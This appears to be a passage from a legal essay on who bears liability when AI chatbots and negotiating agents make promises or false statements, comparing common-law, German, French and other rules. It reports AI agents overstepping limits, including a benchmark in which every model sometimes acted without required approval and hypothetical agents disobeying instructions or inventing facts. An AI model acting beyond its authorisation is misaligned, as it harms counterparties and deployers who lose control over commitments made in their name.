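The fullest of these, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), gives four reasons why the promise of 100,000 yuan was not the provider's. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be anyone's messenger, agent or representative. The provider had not used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intentions. Neither common understanding nor business custom gave Liang good grounds to trust a randomly generated promise. And nothing showed that the provider had said publicly that it would be bound by the model's output.

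Liang also claimed compensation for the false information itself. The court required proof of fault for this claim and found none, because the provider had displayed prominent warnings and used standard techniques to improve accuracy, such as having the model retrieve documents before it answered. Liang said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking facts and pursuing his rights, but he offered no evidence of any loss. The court also found that the false information had not materially influenced his decisions about applying.

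| | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Hangzhou case |
|---|---|---|
| Company behind the chatbot | An airline, on its own website | A technology company offering a general-purpose app |
| Disputed statement | How to claim the airline's own reduced fares | A promise to pay if an answer about a university was wrong |
| What the user did in reliance | Bought two full-price tickets | Nothing that he could prove |
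| Amount claimed | C$880 | 9,999 yuan |
| Award | C$650.88, plus interest and fees | None |

The facts explain most of the difference. Air Canada used its chatbot to tell customers about its services, and the disputed statement was about one of them. Nobody used the Chinese app to promise compensation, so even UNCITRAL's Article 7, which attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system "for that purpose", might not have helped Liang. If a Chinese airline's own chatbot had misstated the airline's refund rules, the second and fourth Hangzhou reasons would be much weaker. Rivers might also have examined attribution more closely if Air Canada's chatbot had promised $100,000 for any wrong answer.

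The court's first reason, that an AI system cannot be even a messenger, is harder to reconcile with *Moffatt*. Taken alone, it would cover even an agent that a manufacturer had expressly set up to negotiate. But the court also asked whether the provider had used the model to convey its intentions, which would have been unnecessary if the first reason were enough to decide the case. This suggests the court would accept, on the right facts, that a company had used an AI system as a tool for making its own statements.

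The two decisions also differ on what counts as care. Rivers found Air Canada careless without knowing how it had built or tested its chatbot, while the Hangzhou court accepted warnings and industry-standard methods as sufficient. An airline that gave the same warnings might win in Hangzhou and lose in British Columbia. But this difference is about fault, and it would remain even if both tribunals agreed on whose statement it was.

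Other cases are less clear. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes an AI system that offered a Chinese security guard a 100,000-yuan contract with its company for the guard's poetry and proposed a signing date. The offer concerned the company's own business, but there is no sign that the company had set the system to acquire poems. Quinn was closer to Air Canada's chatbot, since the dealership itself said Quinn's job was to pass buy-back offers to customers.

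Under either decision, the supplier in the tooling example should be able to attribute the agent's statement to the manufacturer. The manufacturer sent its agent to negotiate with that supplier for that part, which is the authorisation missing in the Hangzhou case. The supplier also has evidence of loss (invoices for 120,000 and an order it turned down), whereas Liang had none.

### Should agency law apply to AI agents?

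Hinojosa cites *Moffatt* in support of apparent authority, although the tribunal never used that doctrine. The main argument for the doctrine is that businesses are better able than customers to prevent mistakes. A business chooses its chatbot, sets the procedures and can monitor the results, while a customer cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. If a general disclaimer protected the business, the business could save on staff and leave its customers to pay for the errors. Hinojosa expects liability to encourage better chatbots and more human review, and rejects the objection that it would hold back innovation.

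Hinojosa's opening example is less persuasive. It comes from a Reddit post about a small British business whose chatbot produced a code for 80% off after a customer pressed it for an hour for larger and larger discounts. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000, and the owner cancelled it and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa accepts that the customer's conduct makes this an easier case. Ordinary agency law would give the customer little help, since anyone who has to argue a shop assistant into an 80% discount has reason to doubt that the assistant is authorised to give it.

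Riedl and Desai use agency law more cautiously, to identify what developers have overlooked, such as disclosure. The law lets outsiders find out whom an agent represents so that they can decide whether to deal with that person, but computer scientists have mostly thought about the agent and its user. The car-buying agent that writes to dealers from a throwaway address shows why this omission matters. Riedl and Desai also warn against equating software with a human agent, because the financial and criminal penalties that discipline people don't affect a program.

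*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues against the analogy between AI agents and human agents. Agency law assumes that an agent is a self-interested person whom the threat of liability can keep loyal to one principal. An AI agent has no such interests, and its behaviour reflects the rules of several parties: the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the one that built the product around it, and the user.

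The paper describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch a new author's book to hundreds of publishers. An AI agent cannot owe the author anything, and LitAI's instructions override the author's, even though the author might think of the AI agent as a representative. The only plausible arrangement, according to the paper, is for LitAI itself to be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

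Much of this concerns loyalty, which is a problem between the author and LitAI. A publisher who receives a misleading pitch has a different complaint, which doesn't depend on whether the software was loyal to anyone. The paper itself notes that protecting outsiders is a major and often overlooked purpose of agency law.

Shared control of an agent does affect outsiders. If a developer's training, a platform's hidden instructions and the manufacturer's brief all shaped the tooling message, the supplier may not know whom to blame. Apparent authority gives a workable answer because it depends on who presented the agent to the supplier. The tool route depends on who was using the agent and gives the same answer. The answer is less obvious when an agent such as Muse sells on Facebook Marketplace, because Meta both supplies the agent and runs the marketplace.

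A better reason for caution is that when an AI agent exceeds its authority, the outsider it misled cannot sue the software. A person who claims authority they don't have may owe the outsider compensation personally. In common-law countries the claim is for breach of an implied warranty of authority, and German law has a similar rule. If courts applied the limits on an agent's authority to AI agents without this personal liability, a supplier could be worse off after dealing with an AI agent than after dealing with a dishonest clerk.

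In a share-offering document quoted by Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic told investors that existing law on agency, defective products and professional negligence developed around human decisions, and that it was unclear whether, and when, an AI agent's actions would bind the user or business deploying it. Companies include even unlikely risks in such documents, so the statement is weak evidence of what courts will do. It also covers only binding obligations, and a deployer could owe compensation for a misleading assurance even if the assurance created no such obligation.

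Apparent authority is most useful for deciding what an outsider could fairly assume about an agent's role. It isn't needed to establish that a company's messages are its own, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* didn't rely on it.

### When the agent disobeys

Suppose the manufacturer had explicitly told its agent never to ask a supplier to begin work before both sides had signed. The agent sent the tooling message anyway, and the supplier did not know about the instruction. This failure is realistic because every model in Liu's benchmark sometimes acted without the approval it needed.

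The message is still the manufacturer's under UNCITRAL's Article 7, because surprise alone does not prevent attribution. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not excuse anyone from complying with the law, and California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. To rely on Article 8, the manufacturer would first have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the message, which is difficult when experiments like Liu's show how often agents overstep. On negligence, Blycha and colleagues similarly argue that a deployer ought to foresee such harm, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published. The manufacturer would also fail to meet Article 8's other condition, since the supplier had no way of knowing that the manufacturer did not expect the message.

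Apparent authority gives the same result if the manufacturer let the supplier believe the agent was running the whole negotiation. A private instruction does not limit what outsiders may assume. If the manufacturer introduced the agent only to collect quotations, a request to start tooling would fall outside that role, and the supplier's case would be much weaker.

If the supplier's claim depends on carelessness, attributing the statement to the manufacturer may not be enough. A court that sees the agent as a tool will examine the manufacturer's own conduct, and a clear instruction to the agent is evidence that the manufacturer took care. A court that applies section 278 by analogy will imagine a human negotiator in the agent's place. A negotiator who told a supplier to start work, knowing that the employer had forbidden it, would plainly be at fault. The employer would be liable for that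 fault, so the instruction would help the supplier's claim.

Even in the first court, the instruction may help the manufacturer less than it seems. Liu's simple rule-based program never exceeded its authority, which suggests that ordinary software can enforce limits that language models sometimes exceed. A manufacturer that relied on a written instruction when it could have used a program to hold back any request to start work would have trouble showing that it had been careful.

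Some businesses are unwilling to wait for courts to settle this. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts. They also quote an Asian payments association that found no agreed standard in its region for who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. Businesses that deal with each other regularly can write their own rule. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses for a framework contract, though neither the European Law Institute nor its governing bodies have yet adopted them. The clauses make each side responsible for its own system, with optional exceptions for an "unexpected outcome".

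The draft gives three definitions of that phrase, and they lead to different results when an agent disobeys its instructions. One covers actions outside limits written into the contract, which both sides can read. Another covers actions that the parties could not reasonably have expected. The third covers any departure from the settings or objectives that the user gave the system. A supplier with any bargaining power should refuse the third definition, because it could release the manufacturer on the basis of an instruction the supplier had never seen.

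Some versions also require the deployer to give prompt notice that it does not wish to be bound, and in one of them a deployer that fails to do so loses the exception. None deals with what the other side spent before the notice came. If the supplier has already made the tooling, it cannot recover the 90,000 it spent, even if the notice is prompt.

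## When do common-law courts make a party pay for a failed negotiation?

Attributing the tooling message to the manufacturer does not by itself entitle the supplier to any money. In common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, the starting rule is that either side may leave a negotiation and each bears its own costs. *Perspectives on precontractual liability in American Law* (2021) confirms that this is the traditional rule in America, and English, Australian and Canadian courts also begin from it.

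Pierre Leval, a federal judge in New York, explained in *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co* (Leval, 1987) that even parties who have settled every disputed point have no contract until they also agree to be bound, because courts would otherwise trap people in obligations they never intended. To recover its money, the supplier needs an exception. It could argue that the manufacturer made a promise it should have expected the supplier to act on, had agreed to negotiate in good faith, misled the supplier, or kept something of value.

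### Promises that someone acted on

Common-law courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Promissory estoppel is the main exception. According to Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, a collection of American teaching materials, the doctrine grew out of disputes over gifts. A parishioner would pledge $100 towards a new church, and the congregation would start building, relying on many such pledges. Courts wanted to enforce these pledges even though the donors had received nothing in exchange.

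The usual American statement of the doctrine is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that many courts follow. The tooling message satisfies some of section 90's elements better than others.

| What section 90 requires | "The order is yours, start tooling" |
|---|---|
| A promise | Arguable. The words seem to promise a contract, but not on any stated terms |
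| The promisor should reasonably expect the promise to lead to action | Clear, since the agent asked for the action |
| The promise does lead to action | Clear. The supplier spent 120,000 and refused another order |
| Only enforcement can avoid injustice | Open. It depends on how reasonable and substantial the reliance was, and how formal the promise |

Under section 90, a promisor can be liable for reliance it should have foreseen, even if it did not. So a manufacturer that never read its agent's message can still be liable for a promise in it, once a court has attributed the message to the manufacturer. That makes section 90 easier to apply to software than any doctrine that depends on dishonesty.

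In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a distributor mistakenly tells an applicant for a radio dealership that the manufacturer has accepted it and that it can start hiring salesmen. The applicant spends $1,150 on preparations and never gets the dealership. It can recover the $1,150 from the distributor, but not the profit it expected on the radios. The manufacturer is liable only in a companion example, where it approved a deliberately false message. If an AI agent had taken the distributor's place, the applicant would have no intermediary to sue, and its claim would depend entirely on whether the agent's statement could be attributed to the manufacturer.

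The best-known commercial case, *Drennan v. Star Paving Co* (Traynor, 1958), also began with a mistake. In July 1955 William Drennan, a building contractor in California, was preparing a bid for a school and took between 50 and 75 subcontractors' bids by telephone in one day. Star Paving offered to do the paving for $7,131.60, the lowest price, so Drennan used that figure in his bid and won the job. When he called at Star's office the next morning, an engineer told him that the figure was wrong. Star refused to do the work for less than $15,000. After looking for several months, Drennan hired another firm for $10,948.60 and sued Star for the difference.

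Roger Traynor, writing for the California Supreme Court, agreed that there was no contract, because Star had withdrawn its bid before Drennan accepted. But he found that the bid implied a promise to keep it open long enough for Drennan to accept it after winning the job. Star stood to gain if Drennan used its figure, since a low paving price improved both companies' chances. Traynor treated Star's mistake as a further reason to enforce the bid, because the figure had misled Drennan about what the paving would cost.

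This reasoning carries over well to an AI agent that misquotes a price, because it does not depend on how the mistake happened. But a contractor who has reason to suspect an error cannot rely on the bid. Drennan had no such reason, because the highest and lowest paving bids in that part of the desert usually differed by 160 per cent. Nor can a contractor reopen the bargaining and still insist on the original price. That rule would have counted against Giacomelli, who answered the BMW dealership's chatbot by asking for more. Gordon Rees' *When Is It Unreasonable for a General Contractor to Rely on a Subcontractor's Bid* describes a more recent Californian case in which the contractor lost because it had ignored every term of the bid except the price.

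The tooling message is a weaker basis for a claim than Star's bid, which gave a price for a defined job. The California Supreme Court later stressed that the claimant must have relied on a promise, and encouragement is not always a promise. Traynor distinguished a case in which a paving company had offered only "some kind of an idea to use" and had said it was unsure what the specifications meant. "You are our first choice" is no firmer than the paving company's statement. If the manufacturer and the supplier had already settled price, quantity and delivery, "the order is yours" would refer to known terms and look much more like a promise.

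American courts have occasionally gone further. In the famous case of *Hoffman v. Red Owl*, the court held a company liable for its representative's assurances, which went beyond what the company would accept. The same thing happens when an AI agent exceeds its authority. But the result in *Hoffman* is unusual. Schwartz and Scott (2007) studied a large sample of appellate cases and found that courts do not impose liability for representations made in preliminary negotiations. Courts were divided only about cases in which the parties had reached a preliminary agreement before one of them spent money. The finding presumably covers encouraging assurances but not lies, since fraud has its own remedy. An American supplier with only the tooling message would probably find it hard to win.

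In England, a party that relied on a promise made during a failed negotiation could not sue on the basis of promissory estoppel. English courts accept the doctrine only as a defence, for example against a landlord who demands rent after promising to waive it.

Australian judges abandoned that restriction in *Waltons Stores v. Maher* (1988). The Mahers were negotiating to replace a building on their land with a new one for Waltons, a retailer, to lease. Waltons' solicitors led them to believe that the lease was all but settled. The timetable was tight, so the Mahers signed their copy and began demolition. Waltons, which was having second thoughts, never signed. It told its solicitors to go slow and kept quiet even after learning that the demolition was under way. By the time it pulled out, the new building was about 40% complete. The High Court of Australia held Waltons to the deal because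 it was unconscionable to stay silent while the Mahers acted on a mistaken belief that Waltons had encouraged.

Suppose a supplier starts making tooling on Monday, relying on an assurance from a manufacturer's AI agent. On Thursday the manufacturer's manager cancels the product and says nothing to the supplier, although he can see from the agent's log that the work has begun. The manufacturer is then in much the same position as Waltons. The result is less certain if the supplier's progress reports went only to the agent. A court might decide that the manufacturer knew whatever its agent had received, as it would for an employee whose job was to read such reports, but it would have to extend that rule from people to software.

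### Agreements to keep negotiating

A letter of intent or term sheet can strengthen the supplier's position. Many deals have no clear offer and acceptance. Klein and Bachechi (1994) point out that international contracts usually emerge from rounds of talks and successive drafts, and courts have had to decide what the parties owe each other during negotiations.

Leval's answer is now standard in New York and Delaware. In what American lawyers call a Type I agreement, the parties have agreed on everything and merely want a more formal document. It binds like any other contract. In a Type II agreement, the parties settle the major terms and commit to negotiate the rest in good faith. They may still end up without a final contract if they honestly disagree about the rest. But neither may renounce the deal, abandon the talks, or insist on conditions that conflict with the agreed terms.

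The case before Leval concerned a $76 million loan to Tribune, which owned the New York *Daily News*. Tribune urgently wanted a firm commitment, and five other lenders had turned it down. Its lawyer advised against signing a letter containing the words "binding agreement", but its treasurer signed anyway. Interest rates then fell sharply, and Tribune refused to continue unless the lender made the loan conditional on a particular accounting treatment. Leval held that Tribune had bound itself to negotiate towards the agreed loan, even though many minor terms were open and its board had yet to approve the final documents. He added that a company can easily protect itself by refusing language such as "firm commitment". Without a lawyer to object, an AI agent told to secure a supplier quickly might accept such language as readily as the treasurer did.

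The tooling message would not create a Type II agreement on its own. Leval recognised a strong presumption against finding an obligation where terms are open and the parties expect to sign formal documents later. In *37celsius Capital Partners, L.P. v. Intel Corporation*, a federal appeals court found that even a written term sheet created no mutual obligation, based on its plain language. But the Delaware Supreme Court (2022) found a duty to negotiate in a settlement between the telecoms companies Cox and Sprint that left material terms of a future contract open.

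Labelling terms as non-binding may not help if a later document refers back to them. In 2006 two American drug companies, SIGA and PharmAthene, drew up a term sheet for licensing an antiviral drug, with the footer "Non Binding Terms". Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms That Express Obligation to Negotiate Agreement in Good Faith* (2013) describes how the companies then signed a loan agreement and a merger agreement, both of which required them, if the merger failed, to negotiate a licence in good faith "in accordance with the terms" of the sheet. After its finances improved, SIGA ended the merger and sought $100 million upfront instead of $6 million, and milestone payments of $235 million instead of $10 million.

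The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2013 that SIGA had negotiated in bad faith. The court rejected a separate finding of promissory estoppel because that doctrine does not apply where an enforceable contract governs the promise. Two years later it upheld damages of $113 million plus interest, according to Cooley's *Agreements to Agree Can Be Broken*.

The court's definition of bad faith makes it harder to sue over an AI agent's conduct. Sullivan & Cromwell note that a party is liable for proposing terms very different from the agreed ones only if it did so in bad faith, meaning that it consciously did wrong for a dishonest purpose. Poor judgment or negligence is not enough. An AI agent told to get the best price might reopen a settled term because its instructions did not mark the term as settled. If no person at the company knew, it is hard to find a conscious wrong. A supplier should therefore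 complain to a human manager at once, because the company can no longer say that nobody knew if the manager then lets the agent carry on.

Other tests depend less on the parties' state of mind. Leval focused on conduct, such as insisting on a condition outside the agreed framework. Farnsworth (1987), in *Precontractual Liability and Preliminary Agreements*, quotes a test from the scholar Charles Knapp, under which bad faith may consist of making demands so unreasonable that no one could expect them to be accepted, combined with a demonstrable advantage in escaping the deal. A court could apply Knapp's test to an AI agent by comparing its demands with the term sheet and checking whether the market had moved in the deployer's favour.

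These claims remain common in Delaware. In May 2026, its Court of Chancery awarded Postbit reliance damages, legal fees and interest over a term sheet that required good-faith negotiation of a merger, as reported in *Delaware Court of Chancery Analyzes Whether a Type II (Preliminary) Agreement Will...* (Garton and Garrett, 2026). In an earlier ruling in the same dispute, published by the Delaware Courts, the court had refused to order the other company to negotiate because good faith is too qualitative for a court to enforce directly. A claimant must also prove its loss. In the Second Circuit's *Givaudan v. Conagen* (2025), the term sheet created a duty to negotiate, but Givaudan recovered nothing because it had no spending that qualified as reliance damages.

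Businesses that want no obligation can still create a full contract by what they say in negotiations. *Preliminary Negotiations or Binding Obligations* (Jeffries, 2012) describes how the broadcaster TBS negotiated to sell two Atlanta sports teams to a buyer named McDavid. Their preliminary agreement said that only a definitive written contract would bind them. After it expired, they kept negotiating for months, and TBS then sold the teams to another buyer on nearly identical terms. A jury found that TBS and McDavid had made an oral contract and awarded McDavid $281 million, and the appeal court upheld the award.

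Jeffries thinks juries tend to misread negotiators. People often say "we have a deal" at the end of a call when they only mean that the lawyers can start drafting, but a jury may take the words literally. An AI agent that adopts this phrase will put it in writing, possibly to several suppliers at once. Jeffries also warns that callous internal emails can turn jurors against a company. An instruction to an agent such as "keep them keen until we have decided" could have the same effect.

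English judges have refused to enforce a duty to negotiate in good faith. In *Walford v. Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business agreed to deal only with the Walfords and then sold to a third party. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that such a duty was unworkable and conflicted with each side's freedom to pursue its own interests. A promise not to talk to rival buyers could be binding, but only for a definite period, and the owners had not agreed to one. The Walfords still kept £700 for wasted expenses because the owners had also made a misrepresentation.

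In *Martel Building v. Canada* (2000), a landlord complained that a government department had been careless in negotiating a lease renewal. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to recognise a duty to negotiate carefully. It reasoned that one side's loss in bargaining is often the other's gain, and that such a duty would discourage useful hard bargaining and require judges to examine failed talks in detail. A Canadian supplier therefore cannot succeed merely by showing that the manufacturer supervised its AI agent badly. It needs something more specific, such as a false statement like the one that won Moffatt his claim against Air Canada.

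### False statements, and whose mind counts

Since *Derry v. Peek* (1889), English courts have defined fraud as making a false statement while knowing that it is false, not believing it to be true, or not caring whether it is true. American courts use a similar test, and in both countries the speaker must also have meant the other side to act on the statement. Both tests depend on a state of mind, so a court has to decide whose mind to examine.

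An AI agent might write "our board approved the budget on Monday" when the board has not met. If a manager told it to write that, the manager has lied through the software. If the manager told it to write whatever would get the supplier started, the manager may have been reckless about the truth, which is enough for fraud. But if the agent invented the approval unprompted, the people who knew that the board had not met did not know about the message, and the software that wrote it is not a person who can be dishonest.

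The supplier might ask the court to combine the AI agent's statement with knowledge held elsewhere in the company, so that the company both made the statement and knew it was false. English courts rejected a similar argument in *Armstrong v. Strain* (1951), where an estate agent unknowingly misdescribed a house and the owner knew about the defects but not about the description. The trial judge reasoned that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one. The question is harder if an AI agent can search the company's files. The software that announced board approval may have had access to the record showing there was none, and it is unsettled whether a company "knows" what its agent could have looked up.

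Silence can also be dishonest. Suppose an agent writes "we intend to order from you" on Monday, when it is true, and a manager who has read the message changes the plan on Thursday. English and American law can require a party to correct an earlier statement that has become false while the other side is still relying on it, but English authority is divided on whether this duty covers changes of intention as well as changes of fact. Either way, the claim depends on someone at the deployer knowing about the message. It is therefore harder to prove fraud against a deployer whose staff never read the agent's correspondence than against one whose staff read all of it, even though the first was less careful.

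Negligence avoids the difficulty because it does not require a belief or an intention. To prove negligent misrepresentation, the supplier must show that the manufacturer owed it a duty of care, that the statement was false or misleading, that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care over it, and that the supplier reasonably relied on it and lost money. Letting an agent make statements about board decisions without giving it access to the board's records would be good evidence of carelessness.

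The hardest element to establish is the duty of care. Courts generally expect businesses that bargain with each other to look after themselves, and New York courts, for instance, require a special relationship that ordinary commercial counterparties seldom have. English courts have recognised a duty of care for statements since *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), and they have applied it where no contract followed. In *Box v. Midland Bank* (1979), a bank manager led a customer to think that head office's approval for a loan was a formality. Head office refused, and the bank was liable. An AI agent makes much the same mistake if it tells a supplier that "sign-off is just a formality" when nobody has consulted the people who must sign.

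This tort also does not cover pure promises. Even if a court reads "the order is yours" as a representation, the message was accurate if the manufacturer had made its choice by the time the supplier received it. A misrepresentation claim then fails unless there was a duty to correct the message.

In English law, section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 makes a careless false statement easier to sue over than negligence law does, but it protects only someone who "has entered into a contract after a misrepresentation" by another party to that contract. The claimant does not have to prove a duty of care or carelessness. Instead, the party responsible for the statement must prove that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. A deployer would struggle to prove that about a sentence none of its staff had seen. When the talks collapse, however, there is no contract between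 the negotiating parties. The supplier's contract to buy steel for the moulds does not count, because it is with the steel merchant, who said nothing false. The Act therefore helps a supplier that a false statement drew into a bad deal, but a supplier that lost money waiting for a deal must prove negligence in the ordinary way.

An Australian supplier can avoid most of these problems. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, which despite its name also protects businesses, prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. The supplier doesn't have to prove a contract or carelessness. A statement about the future counts as misleading if the party that made it had no reasonable grounds for it, and that party must produce some evidence that it had them. If the manufacturer's agent wrote "you will have the contract by Friday", the manufacturer would have to produce some evidence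 that justified the prediction. Of the rules in the four countries, this one suits AI agents best, because a court can decide the case by looking at the message and the facts behind it. But a promise that had reasonable grounds when the agent made it would not breach section 18, even if the manufacturer changed its mind the next day.

### Payment for benefits received

The supplier may also have a claim in restitution, which makes a party pay for a benefit that it would be unjust to keep for nothing. This claim does not require a binding promise or a false statement. In *British Steel v. Cleveland Bridge* (1984), a steelmaker began producing and delivering castings at the buyer's request while the two companies were still arguing about terms. They never reached a contract, but the buyer had to pay a reasonable sum for the castings it had received.

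Most failed negotiations produce nothing comparable. In *Regalian v. London Docklands Development Corporation* (1995), a property developer spent nearly £3 million on designs, surveys and other preparations for a housing scheme while it negotiated with the public body that owned the land. Both sides had agreed to negotiate "subject to contract", which in English law means that nobody is bound before the formal contract. The deal fell through after property prices changed, and the developer recovered nothing. It had spent the money to put itself in a position to win and perform the contract, knowing that either side could withdraw. A deployer could have ordinary software add the same phrase to every message its agent sends. The phrase would be a strong defence to a claim in restitution, but a much weaker one if the same message asked the supplier to start work.

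The tooling is more like the developer's designs than the steelmaker's castings, because the moulds are still in the supplier's factory and the manufacturer has never used them. But the manufacturer's agent asked for the work, and some judges accept that requested work is a benefit even if the person who requested it ends up with nothing useful. Without that argument, the supplier would have to show that the manufacturer took something from the talks and used it, for instance by sending the supplier's improved drawings to a cheaper rival.

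## When do civil-law systems and international rules make a party pay?

A German supplier that received the tooling message would start from a stronger position. In Germany, opening negotiations already obliges each side to consider the other's interests, so the supplier would not need a promise, a term sheet or proof that the manufacturer had kept something of value. A party that culpably breaches this duty must compensate the other, even if no contract follows. Lawyers call this liability culpa in contrahendo, Latin for fault in negotiating. Under French, Dutch, Italian and Chinese law, negotiators must also act in good faith. In all five systems, parties start out free to walk away, but the systems differ on when a party loses that freedom.

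### From a mistaken order to a general duty

The German jurist Rudolf von Jhering set out the idea in 1861. One of his examples was a buyer who means to order 100 pounds of goods but writes 100 hundredweight. The seller ships the larger quantity and the buyer refuses it. Under the legal theory of the time there was no contract, since the buyer had never wanted that much. Jhering argued that the buyer should still pay for the wasted shipment, because the buyer's carelessness had caused it.

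According to von Hein's *Culpa in Contrahendo* (2012), Jhering had only a few situations in mind, and German courts soon went well beyond them. In 1911 Germany's highest court heard the case of a shop customer badly injured by a falling roll of linoleum. Tort law gave the owner a way to escape liability for an employee's mistake, so the court applied a rule of contract law, although the customer had bought nothing. That approach also helps a supplier that has lost only money, because German tort law generally does not cover pure economic loss.

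In 2002 the legislature wrote the doctrine into the German Civil Code, the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*. Under section 311(2), opening negotiations creates a legal relationship between the parties. Under section 241(2), that relationship may require each party to consider the other's rights and interests. If one party breaches this duty, section 280(1) entitles the injured party to compensation, unless the party in breach was not responsible for it.

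That last condition reverses the burden of proof on fault. The supplier has to prove that the manufacturer breached its duty and that the breach caused a loss. The manufacturer must then prove that it was not at fault. This helps the supplier a good deal when an AI agent wrote the message, because the deployer holds the instructions, test results and logs. An English supplier alleging negligence has to show what was careless about a system it has never seen, while a German manufacturer has to produce the records itself to show that it was not at fault.

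The advantage is smaller when the alleged breach is that the manufacturer failed to take care over what its agent wrote, because proving that breach already requires the supplier to prove most of what is needed to show fault. It is also unsettled whether the manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that it supervised its software properly, since some German scholars would apply section 278 to AI agents by analogy.

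### When leaving is wrongful in Germany

Infantino, DiMatteo and colleagues (2023), in *Crossing the Abyss*, explain that under German law, a party that culpably leads the other to trust that they will reach an agreement, then breaks off without justification, owes the other side its reliance loss but does not have to sign the contract. German judgments often use a looser formula, which requires only that the trust be attributable to the party that left. That wording suits AI agents better because a court can attribute an agent's message to its deployer without finding that anyone was careless.

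The duties grow as the talks become more intense, according to *Pre contractual negotiations*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. In 2015 an appeal court in Schleswig-Holstein considered a dispute between an agent selling a stage show and a local organiser. They had agreed on the place, date and fee, but not yet on liability insurance and safety measures. The talks stalled and the agent sued. The court found that the organiser had behaved reasonably, so the agent had to bear its own expenses.

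In a 2005 case in Koblenz, the client came closer to saying "the order is yours". The client wrote to an architect that she would get the architectural work if she drew up plans for a school without charge and the state approved the project. The project went ahead, but the client hired somebody else. The court refused to award her lost profit because the letter had not specified the building, the timetable or her fee. It thought she might have a claim for her reliance loss but did not decide the point.

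The supplier in the tooling example could use the same argument. "The order is yours" means that the manufacturer has made its choice, so it justifies much more trust than "you are our first choice". The manufacturer would reply that it had a good reason to withdraw. German commentators generally accept a rival's better offer as a good reason, and cancelling the product would be at least as good. But the duty to consider the supplier's interests includes a duty to inform it. If the manufacturer cancelled on Thursday and let the supplier carry on until the following Wednesday, the silence alone would allow the supplier to claim what it spent in those six days.

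German courts are much stricter with claimants when the contract needs a notary, as a sale of land does. The formality exists to keep both sides free until they sign, so a party that backs out before then normally owes nothing, even if it had no good reason. The exception is very bad conduct, such as pretending to be ready to sign. If an AI agent gave the same premature assurance about a factory site and about the factory's machines, its deployer would probably have to pay only for the assurance about the machines.

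### Mistakes that the sender can undo

German law now has a rule for Jhering's mistaken buyer. Under section 119 of the German Civil Code, a person who made a declaration without intending its content can avoid it, which means cancelling it as if it had never existed. Section 120 extends this to a declaration that a messenger or a "facility" passed on incorrectly, a rule the drafters wrote with telegraph offices in mind.

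The sender must act promptly after discovering the mistake and, under section 122, must compensate the other side for relying on the declaration, whether or not the sender was at fault. The compensation cannot exceed what the contract would have been worth to the other side, and the sender owes nothing if the other side knew of the mistake or should have noticed it.

This is the closest the older law comes to a rule for a machine's error. The deployer can get out of a contract it did not intend, and the counterparty does not pay for the software's mistake. If the BMW dispute had arisen in Germany, the dealership could have tried to avoid its offer even if Giacomelli had accepted it. If it had succeeded, it would have owed him only what he had spent in reliance on the offer, which was apparently nothing.

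In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these sections to an online shop. A person at the shop had chosen a price of €2,650 for a laptop, but faulty software changed it to €245, and an automatic system confirmed a customer's order. The court let the seller avoid the sale. When an AI agent composes an offer itself, there may be no correct version, like the €2,650 price, to compare it with.

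The German law firm Härting considers an AI agent that orders 1,000 units instead of 100. It thinks the deployer can probably withdraw if the software failed to declare what the deployer wanted, but not merely because the deployer dislikes the result. It says withdrawal is also conceivable if the agent exceeded the scope the deployer had set.

These distinctions will be hard to apply, because German law does not normally excuse a mistake in someone's reasons for making an offer. A builder who adds up the costs wrongly is usually bound by the price. An AI agent that pays 900,000 because it misjudged the market has made the same kind of mistake. If the deployer had set a limit of 800,000, the same payment would look more like a garbled message. A written limit therefore helps a German deployer here because it shows what the deployer intended, but it could count against the deployer in a claim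 based on fault.

The avoidance rule covers only declarations meant to have legal effect, such as offers and acceptances. If the tooling message was only an assurance, there is nothing to avoid, and the supplier has to rely on culpa in contrahendo. The result is rather odd, because a supplier with the same costs can recover them without any argument about fault if the mistaken message was an acceptance, but not if it was an assurance.

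Section 179 covers people who conclude a contract for someone else without authority. If the supposed principal refuses to approve the contract, the other side can demand either performance or compensation from the agent. An agent who did not know they lacked authority owes only the reliance loss, again capped at what the contract was worth to the other side. Software cannot pay, so applying section 179 to an AI agent would mean holding someone else liable in its place, most obviously the deployer. The deployer would then owe about as much as if it had avoided a mistaken declaration under section 119.

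### France and the undisclosed rival

French law treats a bad-faith exit from negotiations as a tort. It has less need than German law to rely on contract principles, because French tort law covers pure economic loss. Article 1112 of the French Civil Code lets the parties begin, continue and break off talks freely, but requires them to act in good faith throughout. Infantino and colleagues point out that this duty is a matter of public policy, so the parties cannot exclude it. If a deployer has its agent add "non-binding" to every message, the other side's trust may be less reasonable, but the duty still applies.

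The leading decision is *Manoukian* (2003). The Manoukian company was negotiating to buy another company's shares, and the parties had twice revised a draft agreement. Meanwhile, the sellers negotiated with a rival and sold to it, having let Manoukian believe that only their accountant's absence was delaying the signature. France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, agreed that the draft was not binding. It still held the sellers liable because the talks were far advanced and they had not told Manoukian about the rival.

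Selling to somebody else did not by itself make the seller liable. In a 2013 case, the parties had signed a letter that settled the number and price of some shares, but not the seller's warranty for the company's debts. The plans behind the purchase fell through, and the seller later sold the shares to a third party. The Court of Cassation found that the letter obliged the parties to negotiate in good faith, and that the seller had done so.

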